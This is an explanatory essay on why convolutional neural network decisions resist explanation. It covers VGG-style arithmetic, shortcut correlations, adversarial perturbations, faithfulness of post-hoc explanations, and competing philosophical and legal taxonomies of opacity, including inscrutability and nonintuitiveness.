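# Why the decisions of convolutional neural networks resist explanation: model complexity and counterintuitive correlations

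## What does a convolutional network compute, and what would explain its decision?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that takes an image and produces an answer about it, such as the name of the object it shows or the outline of a tumour, by passing the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose how the layers are arranged, but the rules for telling one kind of object from another are encoded in millions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples that people have labelled. The output is only a label or outline, so a doctor or engineer who wants the reasons behind it has to recover them from the arithmetic.

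Researchers used CNNs to read handwritten characters in the 1990s, and the design became standard in computer vision after 2012, when a deep CNN won the ImageNet contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Computer vision now also uses vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software that outlines organs and tumours before radiation treatment. It reports that most of this software is still built on the U-Net, a convolutional design, and that transformers have not replaced CNNs in clinical practice.

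Part of the reason is that medical datasets are often small. A convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) cites several comparisons in which CNNs beat compact transformers on small or moderate-sized medical datasets. Hardware also matters. Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, call CNNs the most mature option for processing local detail efficiently, which suits portable scanners and other small devices. Outside medicine, astronomers commonly use small, purpose-built CNNs to sort alerts from sky surveys, according to *Pre-training vision models for the classification of alerts from wide-field time-domain surveys* (2025).

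The lead varies. In *Easy Peeler* (2026), a study of software that aligns medical scans, transformers supplied the better image features on eight of ten datasets. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) found transformers in only 20 of the 213 studies covered by *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, but transformers were the fastest-growing category.

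### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network that is easy to follow because nearly all its layers do the same thing. It is usually called VGG, after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. During training, its input is an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, or 150,528 numbers. The only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel.

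The first layer consists of filters, or kernels, which are small grids of weights, in this case 3 × 3. Each filter slides across the image, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Each sum becomes one number in a new grid, called a feature map.

Suppose a filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1 is applied to a greyscale image. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch where the left and middle columns have the value 20 and the right column 200, each row contributes 180 and the sum is 540. If the columns are reversed, the sum is −540. The filter therefore gives a large positive number wherever a dark area meets a brighter one on its right, and its feature map shows where these edges are.

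To complete the layer, the computer adds a constant, the bias, to each sum and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The −540 becomes 0. Without the ReLU, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

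A colour image has three channels, so a filter in VGG's first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The layer has 64 such filters and produces 64 feature maps, which are the channels of the next layer's input. A filter in the second layer spans all 64 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. From this layer on, filters respond to combinations of the features detected by the previous layer's filters rather than directly to colours.

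A filter applies the same 27 weights at every position in the image. A unit connected to the entire image would need 150,528 weights and would have to learn the same pattern separately at each position, whereas a filter learns it once.

Between groups of layers comes pooling, which shrinks the maps. VGG's version takes each 2 × 2 block of a feature map and keeps only the largest of the four numbers. Dumoulin and Visin's general formula gives the size of the result. For an input i cells wide, a window k cells wide, a step of s cells and a border of p zeros on each side, the output width is ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. VGG's filters (k = 3, s = 1, p = 1) keep a width of 224 at 224, and its pooling (k = 2, s = 2, p = 0) cuts it to 112. The 16-layer version runs through five rounds of this:

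| Round | Convolutional layers | Channels | Width and height before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 | 112 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 | 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 | 28 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 | 7 |

Numbers in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image. With 3 × 3 filters, a number in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the image, one in the second layer on a 5 × 5 patch, and one in the third on a 7 × 7 patch. Pooling makes the patches grow faster. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred three layers of 3 × 3 filters to one layer of 7 × 7 filters because the three layers apply the ReLU three times instead of once and need fewer weights. If the input and output of every layer have C channels, the three layers need 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C².

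After the fifth round, 512 maps of 7 × 7 remain, or 25,088 numbers. Three further layers, in which every unit connects to every number in the layer before it, turn these into 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000 scores, one for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Its value for class k is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the score of that class. The class with the largest value is the network's answer. The full computation uses about 138 million weights, and every step before the softmax is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison of two numbers.

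### How training sets the weights

The network learns its filters during training, and nobody designs them by hand. Most of the weights start as small random numbers, so the untrained network's answers are worthless. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then uses backpropagation to calculate whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step many times.

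The measure of error is called the loss. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, L = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, given for example in *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025). ŷᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks on 1.3 million photographs for 370,000 rounds, with a batch of 256 photographs in each round. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

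The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, not on how the network produced those outputs. Simonyan and Zisserman also penalised large weights and switched off random units during training, but both measures are meant to help the network with new images, and neither favours rules that a person would recognise. Using any pixel pattern that correlates with the label lowers the loss, so training tends to make the network rely on it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

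*Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Aaron Bornstein, Nautilus, 2016) describes a network that answers questions about pictures, built by Dhruv Batra, then at Virginia Tech, and colleagues. The network took in one small patch of an image at a time, so they could record which parts it used. When asked whether a window had drapes, it never looked at the window. It started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. Rooms with beds apparently tended to have drapes in the training pictures. Batra described what such systems pick up as "facts about the dataset," as opposed to facts about the world.

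A rule of this kind works as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of CNNs that detect tears in the body's main artery, lists the differences it can come from in medicine, which are in patients, equipment or ways of working. Researchers seldom measure its effect. None of the 213 brain-tumour studies that Brak and colleagues examined reported how far performance fell on data from a different source.

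An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image that is too small for people to notice but changes the network's answer. Researchers define "small" with a bound, ε (epsilon). No pixel value may change by more than ε, so if δ is the perturbation, |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. Some experiments limit the combined size of all the changes instead. To find a perturbation, an attacker can use the same method as in training, but hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels until the loss for some wrong label is low.

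Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y) over images x and labels y, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss L(x + δ, y) that any permitted perturbation δ can produce. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the δ that raises the loss the most for each image, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse then no longer help to lower the loss.

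### What "explain this decision" can ask

Someone who asks for an explanation of the answer about the drapes may want any of four things.

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know which parts of the image mattered. Here it was the lower part, where the bed was. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), legal scholar Andrew Selbst and computer scientist Solon Barocas call this an outcome-based explanation, one that gives the facts relevant to a decision but leaves out the rules. They point to American credit law as an example. A lender who turns down an applicant must state the reasons, but need not disclose the scoring formula.

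Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know what the network computed from the parts of the image that mattered. Knowing that the lower part of a picture mattered does not tell them whether the network responded to the shape of a bed, the texture of a blanket or the colour of a carpet. Selbst and Barocas call a description of the rules a model follows a logic-based explanation. They read the European Union's data protection law as requiring one, because it grants people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic accounts, which follow the individual operations, from functional ones, which describe how input relates to output overall. It also distinguishes local accounts of a single case from global accounts of what the model responds to in general.

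A third question is why the pattern correlates with the label. Inspecting the weights cannot answer it, because the reason lies in the world or in how people collected the data. Drapes correlate with beds because people hang drapes in bedrooms, and perhaps also because of which bedrooms get photographed. That reason is easy to find, but in other cases the pattern may be clear while the reason for its correlation with the label remains unknown.

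Finally, they may be asking whether it is right to rely on the pattern, which depends on the purpose. The bed is a fair basis for guessing whether similar photographs contain drapes, but it is useless for checking whether a particular bedroom still needs them. Selbst and Barocas note that soundness involves both whether the relationship is valid and whether it is acceptable to base a decision on it, so a valid cue can still be an unacceptable basis for a decision.

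These requests are easy to confuse because, when the cues are familiar, an answer to one seems to answer them all. If told that a network recognised a cat by its ears, most people would ask nothing further, because they already know why ears go with cats. Selbst and Barocas argue that people rely on intuition in this way without noticing. They say intuition can be blocked by inscrutability, when the rules are too complex to follow, or by nonintuitiveness, when the rules are clear but nobody can say why they hold.

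### Explanations made after the fact

Most attempts to explain a CNN's decisions are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after training without changing the network. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours each region of the image by its importance score. Only 40 of the 213 studies in Brak and colleagues' review used any explanation method. The most common were Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which are all post-hoc.

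Because the explanation comes from outside the network, it can be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, how convincing it seems to people. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally to images. Its example is a text generator that is trained on justifications written by people and then writes one for a model's decision. The generator's justifications will sound sensible, but nothing makes them match the model's computation.

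They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. They also do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

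## What are the two sources of opacity, and how do they differ?

How good an explanation needs to be depends on what made the decision hard to understand. Extending an earlier list by Jenna Burrell, Selbst and Barocas sort the common complaints about automated decisions into four kinds: secrecy, the need for specialised knowledge, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. They argue that secrecy and a lack of expertise can make any decision hard to understand, and that only inscrutability and nonintuitiveness set machine learning apart.

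Secrecy can mean that people don't know a company or government scores them at all, or that they know about the score but not how it works. Companies may withhold the details because a formula that cost money to develop may be a trade secret, and because applicants who knew it could change their behaviour to get a better score. Both reasons also apply to a rulebook that clerks follow by hand. Lack of expertise is also an ordinary obstacle. A common proposal is to make companies publish their source code, but only readers with some programming training can make sense of code, and even they may struggle.

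A network can be free of both problems and still be opaque. Simonyan and Zisserman publicly released the weights of their two best VGG networks, and any competent engineer can run them. But inspecting the weights does not explain why the network classifies a particular photograph as a cat.

### Inscrutability

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension." Interdependence matters as much as number. A telephone directory has many entries, but a reader can understand each one without the others.

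They tie this kind of complexity to four mathematical properties. A model is linear if the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes. If each year at the same address adds two points to a credit score, anyone can work out that ten years will add twenty. When a model isn't linear, even simple arithmetic can produce results people don't expect. A grain of rice, doubled every day, becomes more than 536 million grains on the thirtieth day.

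A model is monotonic if raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. It is continuous if a small change in an input never makes the output jump. Its dimensionality is the number of variables it uses. People cannot visualise more than three variables, and the more variables there are, the harder it is to keep their interactions in mind.

A single input in one real credit-scoring system violated the first three conditions. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor described the system in 1980, in a passage that Selbst and Barocas quote. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than 6 months received 39 points, those there for 6 to 17 months received 30, and those there for 18 to 41 months received 27. Applicants did not receive 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. The score therefore fell and then rose with time at an address, and an applicant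 could lose nine points overnight. Length of residence was only one of the system's inputs.

A CNN is far more complex than this. As the edge filter whose rows read −1, 0, 1 slides across an image, its right-hand column passes over each pixel first and its left-hand column later. Brightening one pixel by 10 therefore raises some numbers in the feature map by 10 and lowers others by 10. The ReLU then turns negative results into zero, so the surrounding pixels determine how much of the change survives. Later layers add and subtract these results again. Whether a brighter pixel raises or lowers the score for "cat" depends on the rest of the picture, so the relationship is neither linear nor monotonic.

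A CNN's scores vary continuously with its input, because sums, the ReLU and pooling are all continuous operations. But the scores can change very steeply, and the network's answer switches abruptly when one class's score overtakes another's. Adversarial perturbations exploit this. The input also has many dimensions, 150,528 in VGG's case.

All four properties affect how easily a person can run a model in their head, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. A complete simulation gives the right output for any input, while a partial one covers only how some of the inputs affect the output. Selbst and Barocas concede that this is a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding," because a person could predict what a model will do without knowing why. They treat it as a minimum and call a model inscrutable once it is too complex for people to simulate.

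By that standard, CNNs are inscrutable by a wide margin. Based on its layer sizes, the 16-layer VGG network needs about 15.5 billion multiplications to process each photograph. A person doing one every second, day and night, would need about 490 years to calculate its output for one photograph. Partial simulation is more realistic, since someone who had studied the network that answered questions about drapes could probably predict that it would look for a bed.

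Lipton's definition requires a person to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), objects that following a model from one input to one output does not make the whole model transparent. Some programs have one path that is easy to trace, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest of the program remains obscure. Requiring people to follow every path would be a fairer test, but there are infinitely many possible inputs, so they would need to understand in general how the parts work together.

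Creel also argues that a person could check every step and still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. For example, someone with the weights and an image could trace each unit's response in a small neural network and predict the label, but still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. The same would be true of a person who had 490 years. Simulatability is therefore necessary for understanding a network, as Selbst and Barocas say, but far from sufficient.

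### Nonintuitiveness

A rule can be easy to follow and still make no sense. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, imagines marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. The rule might be to show sandals to people who eat bananas and boots to people who eat apples. Anyone could apply it without a computer, but if it sold more shoes, nobody could say why.

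Selbst and Barocas call such a rule "nonintuitive." The statistical relationship is easy to identify, but people cannot "weave a sensible story" to account for it, and intuition gives them nothing to reason with. They chose this word over two more common ones, "unintuitive" and "counterintuitive." They use "unintuitive" for a result that people would not expect but easily understand once someone explains it, such as the link between beds and drapes. "Counterintuitive" describes the opposite of what people expect, such as a model's finding that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die.

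To show the difference, they imagine that the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors know that asthma affects breathing, so they have reason to suspect an error if a model treats it as a good sign. They have no such expectation about skin cancer and pneumonia. It would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data, but no expert could explain it.

Critics of nonintuitive rules want decisions to rest on reasons that match their understanding of the subject. They are not asking for more disclosure, since everyone can already see the rules. Their standard resembles what social scientists call face validity, the subjective sense that a measurement is credible because it fits what people already know. Machine learning is especially likely to fail this standard because one of its main attractions is finding patterns that people would not have thought of.

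Whether a pattern counts as nonintuitive also depends on who is looking at it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The correlation seems baffling at first. In an interview, the chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that installing a browser is the mark of an informed person who makes active choices. This suggestion makes the correlation seem reasonable, although it came with no new evidence. People who are better at thinking of explanations will find fewer patterns nonintuitive, but some of their explanations will be false.

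Selbst and Barocas disagree with the common criticism that strange rules come from "mere correlation" and that models should rely on causes instead. In their view, critics are bothered by correlations that fit no familiar causal story, and a model of the true causes might not fit one either. Even an ordinary action can depend on many things, including a person's mood, sleep, food and deliberate choices. Careful experiments can also reveal causes that are as unexpected as any correlation in a database. For instance, a clinical trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how. Conversely, people easily understand why beds and drapes go together, although neither causes the other.

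Selbst and Barocas go too far when they say that the only advantage of a causal model in such cases would be more reliable predictions. Knowing causes also lets people work out what will happen if they change something, a point that Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Seeing a bed is a reason to expect drapes, but removing the bed will not remove the drapes. Machine learning systems usually learn only from what appears together in their data, so they can predict drapes from the presence of a bed but not the effect of moving the bed. Selbst and Barocas are still right that causal models need not be intuitive, since someone may know that an intervention works and have no idea why.

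### How the two combine

People must be able to read a rule before they can judge whether it makes sense. As Selbst and Barocas write, "there can be nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation." Overcoming inscrutability is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because even a simple model may rest on relationships that nobody can explain.

They illustrate this with work by Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, who built deliberately simple models to predict whether people will commit further crimes. The models are short enough to read, and they also seem sensible. Selbst and Barocas point out that the researchers had limited themselves to inputs that each have an intuitive connection with reoffending. The same method with other inputs could have produced a model that was simple enough to inspect but too strange to square with intuition. Simplicity and good sense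 are separate achievements, so a model can have either, both or neither:

| | People can say why the patterns predict the outcome | People cannot say why the patterns predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the rules** | A short credit scorecard that deducts points for missed payments | A rule that chooses shoe advertisements by breakfast fruit |
| **People cannot follow the rules** | A credit score in which hundreds of familiar facts, such as income and past debts, affect one another's weight | A CNN that combines millions of weights into patterns with no equivalent in human perception |

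If nobody can follow the rules of the credit score with hundreds of familiar facts, nobody can be sure that every rule is sensible. Taylor's scoring system used a familiar input, the time an applicant had spent at an address, but gave a bonus to people who had just moved in. The reason for that bonus is far from obvious, and a reader who knew only the list of inputs would not have suspected it. Familiar inputs make it likely, but not certain, that people could explain the rules if they could read them.

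With a CNN, people lack even this clue. A credit score's inputs have names, and experts usually chose them because they seemed relevant, whereas a CNN's inputs are pixels. The brightness of a single pixel has no intuitive connection with cats, so people can't tell whether the network relies on sensible patterns until they work out which patterns it builds from the pixels. The answer may also vary between photographs, because the same network can respond to ears in one and to something unrecognisable in another.

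The two problems call for different remedies. Inscrutability requires a sensible description of the rules, whereas nonintuitiveness requires a satisfying account of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas criticize both the law and the technical research on explanation for dealing almost entirely with inscrutability. To address nonintuitiveness, they look outside the model, to records of how people developed it. A perfect description of a CNN would remove its inscrutability but might reveal much nonintuitiveness that nobody could have noticed before.

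### Features that people have no words for

Selbst and Barocas wrote mainly about credit, employment and similar decisions, and they discuss the hardest case for image classifiers in a footnote. They note that a deep network can learn which features of an image to use. It will usually learn to detect edges, which people also see, but it may construct other features that have "no equivalent in human cognition" and so cannot be described. They treat this as a kind of inscrutability and set it aside because experts normally define the features by hand in credit scoring and similar fields.

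In image classification, the network learns its own features, which makes inscrutability harder to distinguish from nonintuitiveness. Suppose researchers found a filter in VGG's second layer that responded more strongly to photographs of cats than to other photographs, but the pattern resembled nothing they had ever seen, even when enlarged. They could print the filter's 576 weights, calculate its response to any picture and measure how that response affected the score for "cat." They could not describe the pattern in words, which suggests inscrutability. They also could not say why the statistical relationship they had found holds, which makes it nonintuitive.

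The definitions suggest that the pattern is nonintuitive rather than inscrutable. Inscrutable rules are too numerous and entangled to follow, whereas the researchers would have isolated a single rule that they could apply to any image. Before they found the filter, its pattern was one among a vast number, and the obstacle was inscrutability. Research can therefore turn an inscrutable pattern into a nonintuitive one without making it any more meaningful.

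The example also shows a step that the study of credit scoring makes easy to miss. When an analyst finds that a credit model relies on income, everyone already knows what that variable refers to. Researchers who isolate a variable inside a CNN may have an exact formula for it and still not know what it corresponds to in the world. Until they do, they can hardly begin to ask why it correlates with cats. The distinction between following a rule and knowing why it holds still applies to images, but between the two, researchers must also find out what the rule's variables represent.

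### Other ways to divide opacity

In 2016, Burrell listed three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation." The phrase covers both how much people can follow and the kind of meaning they look for. It does not cover Ohm's shoe rule, which involves few dimensions and ordinary words. Selbst and Barocas added nonintuitiveness to this account.

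Creel asks what even skilled users may not know about their software, leaving aside secrecy and technical illiteracy. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that users can have any of these without the others. The philosopher Paul Humphreys held instead that breaking a program down into acceptable steps would also reveal its overall algorithm. A neural network is a good counterexample to his view, because its steps are available to anyone while its high-level rules are not.

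Creel's scheme also covers errors unrelated to what a network has learned. Scientists on a large astronomical survey ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors previously unknown in their field. Cosmic rays can corrupt data from telescopes carried by balloons by flipping bits in their electronics. An odd answer from an image classifier might likewise come from a software bug or a hardware fault. Someone who looks only for inscrutable or nonintuitive rules will miss such causes, because both concepts concern a model's rules and not the code or hardware that runs them.

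Facchini and Termine argue that opacity depends on who wants to understand a system and for what purpose, and that Burrell and Creel pay too much attention to the inside of the system. Computer scientists usually regard a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, as transparent and a deep network as opaque. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find them equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Some researchers who study human vision prefer deep networks to models made of explicit rules, because the networks also suggest how a brain-like system could carry out the task.

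They propose three kinds of opacity. Access opacity means that people cannot find out how a system works, whether because of secrecy, a lack of training or complexity, so it covers Burrell's whole list. Semantic opacity means that people cannot interpret what the system has learned or the steps it takes. The weights of a neural network are the standard example, because the only reason anyone can give for their values is that they reduce the error. Link opacity means that scientists cannot learn enough from a model about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind what it predicts. These kinds are logically independent, but one can lead to another. If scientists cannot tell what a model's variables mean, they cannot use them to understand what it predicts, as with the imaginary cat filter.

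Link opacity resembles nonintuitiveness, but it remains until people have information about what produces a pattern. A pattern stops being nonintuitive once people have an explanation that satisfies them, even if it is wrong. For example, the explanation for the browser finding made the correlation seem sensible but left its real cause unknown. Link opacity, Facchini and Termine's concept, is better suited to science, where the aim is to learn how something works. Selbst and Barocas's concept of nonintuitiveness better describes what happens when someone reads an explanation and decides whether to accept it.

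The following table shows roughly how the schemes correspond.

| Obstacle | Selbst and Barocas | Burrell | Creel | Facchini and Termine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone withholds information | Secrecy | Deliberate secrecy | Left out | Access opacity |
| The reader lacks training | Specialised knowledge | Technical illiteracy | Left out | Access opacity |
| The rules are too complex | Inscrutability | Opacity of scale | Functional or structural opacity | Access opacity |
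| The features have no human meaning | Inscrutability | Opacity of scale | No separate category | Semantic opacity |
| Nobody can say why the pattern holds | Nonintuitiveness | No category | No category | Link opacity |
| Something went wrong in a particular run | No category | No category | Run opacity | Access opacity |

Another division separates the trained network from the process that produced it. Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Facchini and Termine distinguish the training data, the training procedure and the learned model, and point out that each can be opaque on its own. Philosophers of science call it inference-opacity when experts who inspect a network cannot say why it gives its outputs, and training-opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. The terms what-opacity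 and how-opacity similarly distinguish what a network has learned from how it changed in response to the data.

VGG is opaque in both respects, although its training procedure is public. Simonyan and Zisserman described every step, but nobody can trace how so many small adjustments gave a particular weight its value. Even a complete record of the adjustments would do little to explain a nonintuitive pattern, and the training photographs are more likely to help.

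## How much of the difficulty comes from size alone?

People most often blame a CNN's size for making its decisions hard to explain. Size can mean the number of weights, which determines how long a full written description of the network would be. It can also mean the number of calculations, which determines how long a person would need to work through one decision. A CNN performs far more calculations than it has weights because it uses each weight many times.

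ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN from 2015, has a layer of 3 × 3 filters that turns 64 feature maps into 64 new ones, each 56 × 56 cells. Like the filters in VGG's second layer, each filter has 576 weights, so the whole layer has 36,864. Each set of 64 maps holds 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 numbers. A fully connected layer, with a separate weight between every input number and every output number, would need 200,704², or about 40 billion, weights.

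Most of the saving comes from connecting each output only to nearby inputs. Each output depends on 576 inputs instead of 200,704, so the layer would need about 116 million weights even if every position had its own filters. Using the same filters at all 3,136 positions reduces this to 36,864 weights. Sharing weights does not reduce the arithmetic, so the computer still carries out about 116 million multiplications.

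VGG is similar. Its last three layers, which are fully connected, hold about 124 million of its 138 million weights but do less than 1% of its multiplications. The convolutional layers have fewer than 15 million weights, and the network uses each one an average of about 1,000 times per photograph.

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and needs about 4 billion multiplications per photograph, each followed by an addition. A person doing one multiplication and addition per second would need more than a century, about a quarter of the time VGG would take. Nobody could check either network's decisions by hand, but size may not be the only obstacle, and someone might still be able to summarise the calculation in a few sentences.

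### Adding one property at a time

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen proposed a test for what makes neural networks opaque. He takes a model that people agree is transparent, adds one property of neural networks and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a neural network instead could mislead if opacity has several causes. If a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

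His transparent models are small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each input. He asks separately whether each property causes inference-opacity, which concerns the model's outputs, and training-opacity, which concerns the origin of its weights. These are his verdicts:

| Property | Meaning | Makes the outputs opaque? | Makes the training opaque? |
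|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values that vary smoothly, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that do not change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

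A decision tree with a million nested questions is opaque even though each question is simple. Naive Bayes is less obviously opaque, because a reader can inspect its weights one at a time. Søgaard imagines using it to classify increasingly long film reviews. A reader can easily see that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, but can't keep thousands of words in mind. The model's training stays transparent at any size, because each weight is a simple statistic of the data.

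Neither continuity nor nonlinearity makes a model hard to explain by itself. Small naive Bayes classifiers use continuous probabilities, and small decision trees are nonlinear, yet people can understand both. For example, a tree may accept red cylinders and blue boxes but reject blue cylinders and red boxes, so that neither colour nor shape counts for or against an object by itself. The ReLU is also familiar, since it works like a simple tax on income above a certain threshold.

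On instrumentality, Søgaard compares a network's hidden units to mass, which is volume multiplied by density. A unit that combined those two inputs would be no harder to understand than mass. But physicists have a name and a theory for mass, and nobody has either for a pattern like the imaginary cat filter's. The comparison shows that combining variables doesn't in itself make a unit hard to understand, but it doesn't show that every small combination is meaningful to people.

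Søgaard concludes with the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. If he is right, the other properties matter only because neural networks are large.

### Is nonlinearity harmless in a small network?

One reason to doubt that size alone explains the difficulty is that even a small network can compute a complicated function. Suppose every layer of a network applies the rule f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) to a number between 0 and 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, so the graph of one layer has two straight pieces. Each added layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers contain only 20 ReLUs but produce 1,024 pieces, and 20 layers produce more than a million. Without the ReLUs, the output would be a single straight line however many layers there were.

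This network is still easy to describe, because someone designed it to fold a line in half repeatedly. Trained networks come with no such description. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks, to test how well people can explain them. Some of these networks read a list of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time, but like CNNs they consist of weighted sums and ReLUs and use the same weights repeatedly.

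The smallest network has 10 weights, takes lists of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. Its output is linear within each of a few regions of possible inputs, so the researchers could examine the regions one by one and work out the error rate from the weights. They warn that this method fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The network for lists of three numbers has 32 weights, and they needed approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis. They believe they more or less fully understand it. The network for lists of ten numbers has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time, but they could not fully explain it after substantial effort.

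The network is small enough to print on one page. Processing one list takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, which a person could do by hand in less than an hour at one per second. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of the five roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected. A reader who took up ARC's challenge found that switching off almost any unit badly damaged the network's accuracy.

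Without the ReLUs, the network would still have all 432 weights, but it would be equivalent to a table of 100 numbers, each giving the effect of one number in the list on the score of one position. So the difficulty does not come from the 432 weights alone.

Søgaard could reply that a long chain of ReLUs is a kind of size, and he does say that only long chains would be hard to follow. He could also object that ARC asks for too much. ARC wants an explanation to predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as testing it on random inputs would. For full understanding, the explanation must also rely on no more bits of unexplained coincidence than training could have put into the network. The analysis of the 10-weight network relies on about 40 bits. Someone who only wants to know roughly what the units do might be satisfied much sooner.

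The objection about ARC's standard has some merit, but calling 432 weights large would make the hypothesis meaningless. A more plausible explanation is that people struggle with the number of cases they must consider, and that nonlinearity multiplies the cases a given number of weights can produce. A test that adds one property at a time to a small model cannot detect this, because the effect comes from nonlinearity and depth together. Size is enough to make a model opaque, as Søgaard says, but a nonlinear model can become opaque at a far smaller size than a linear one.

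### The cost of finding an explanation

Computers might find short explanations of calculations that people cannot follow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard this is for models that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values fix the answer, whatever the other inputs are. The entire list is always a sufficient reason, so the useful question is how small one can be.

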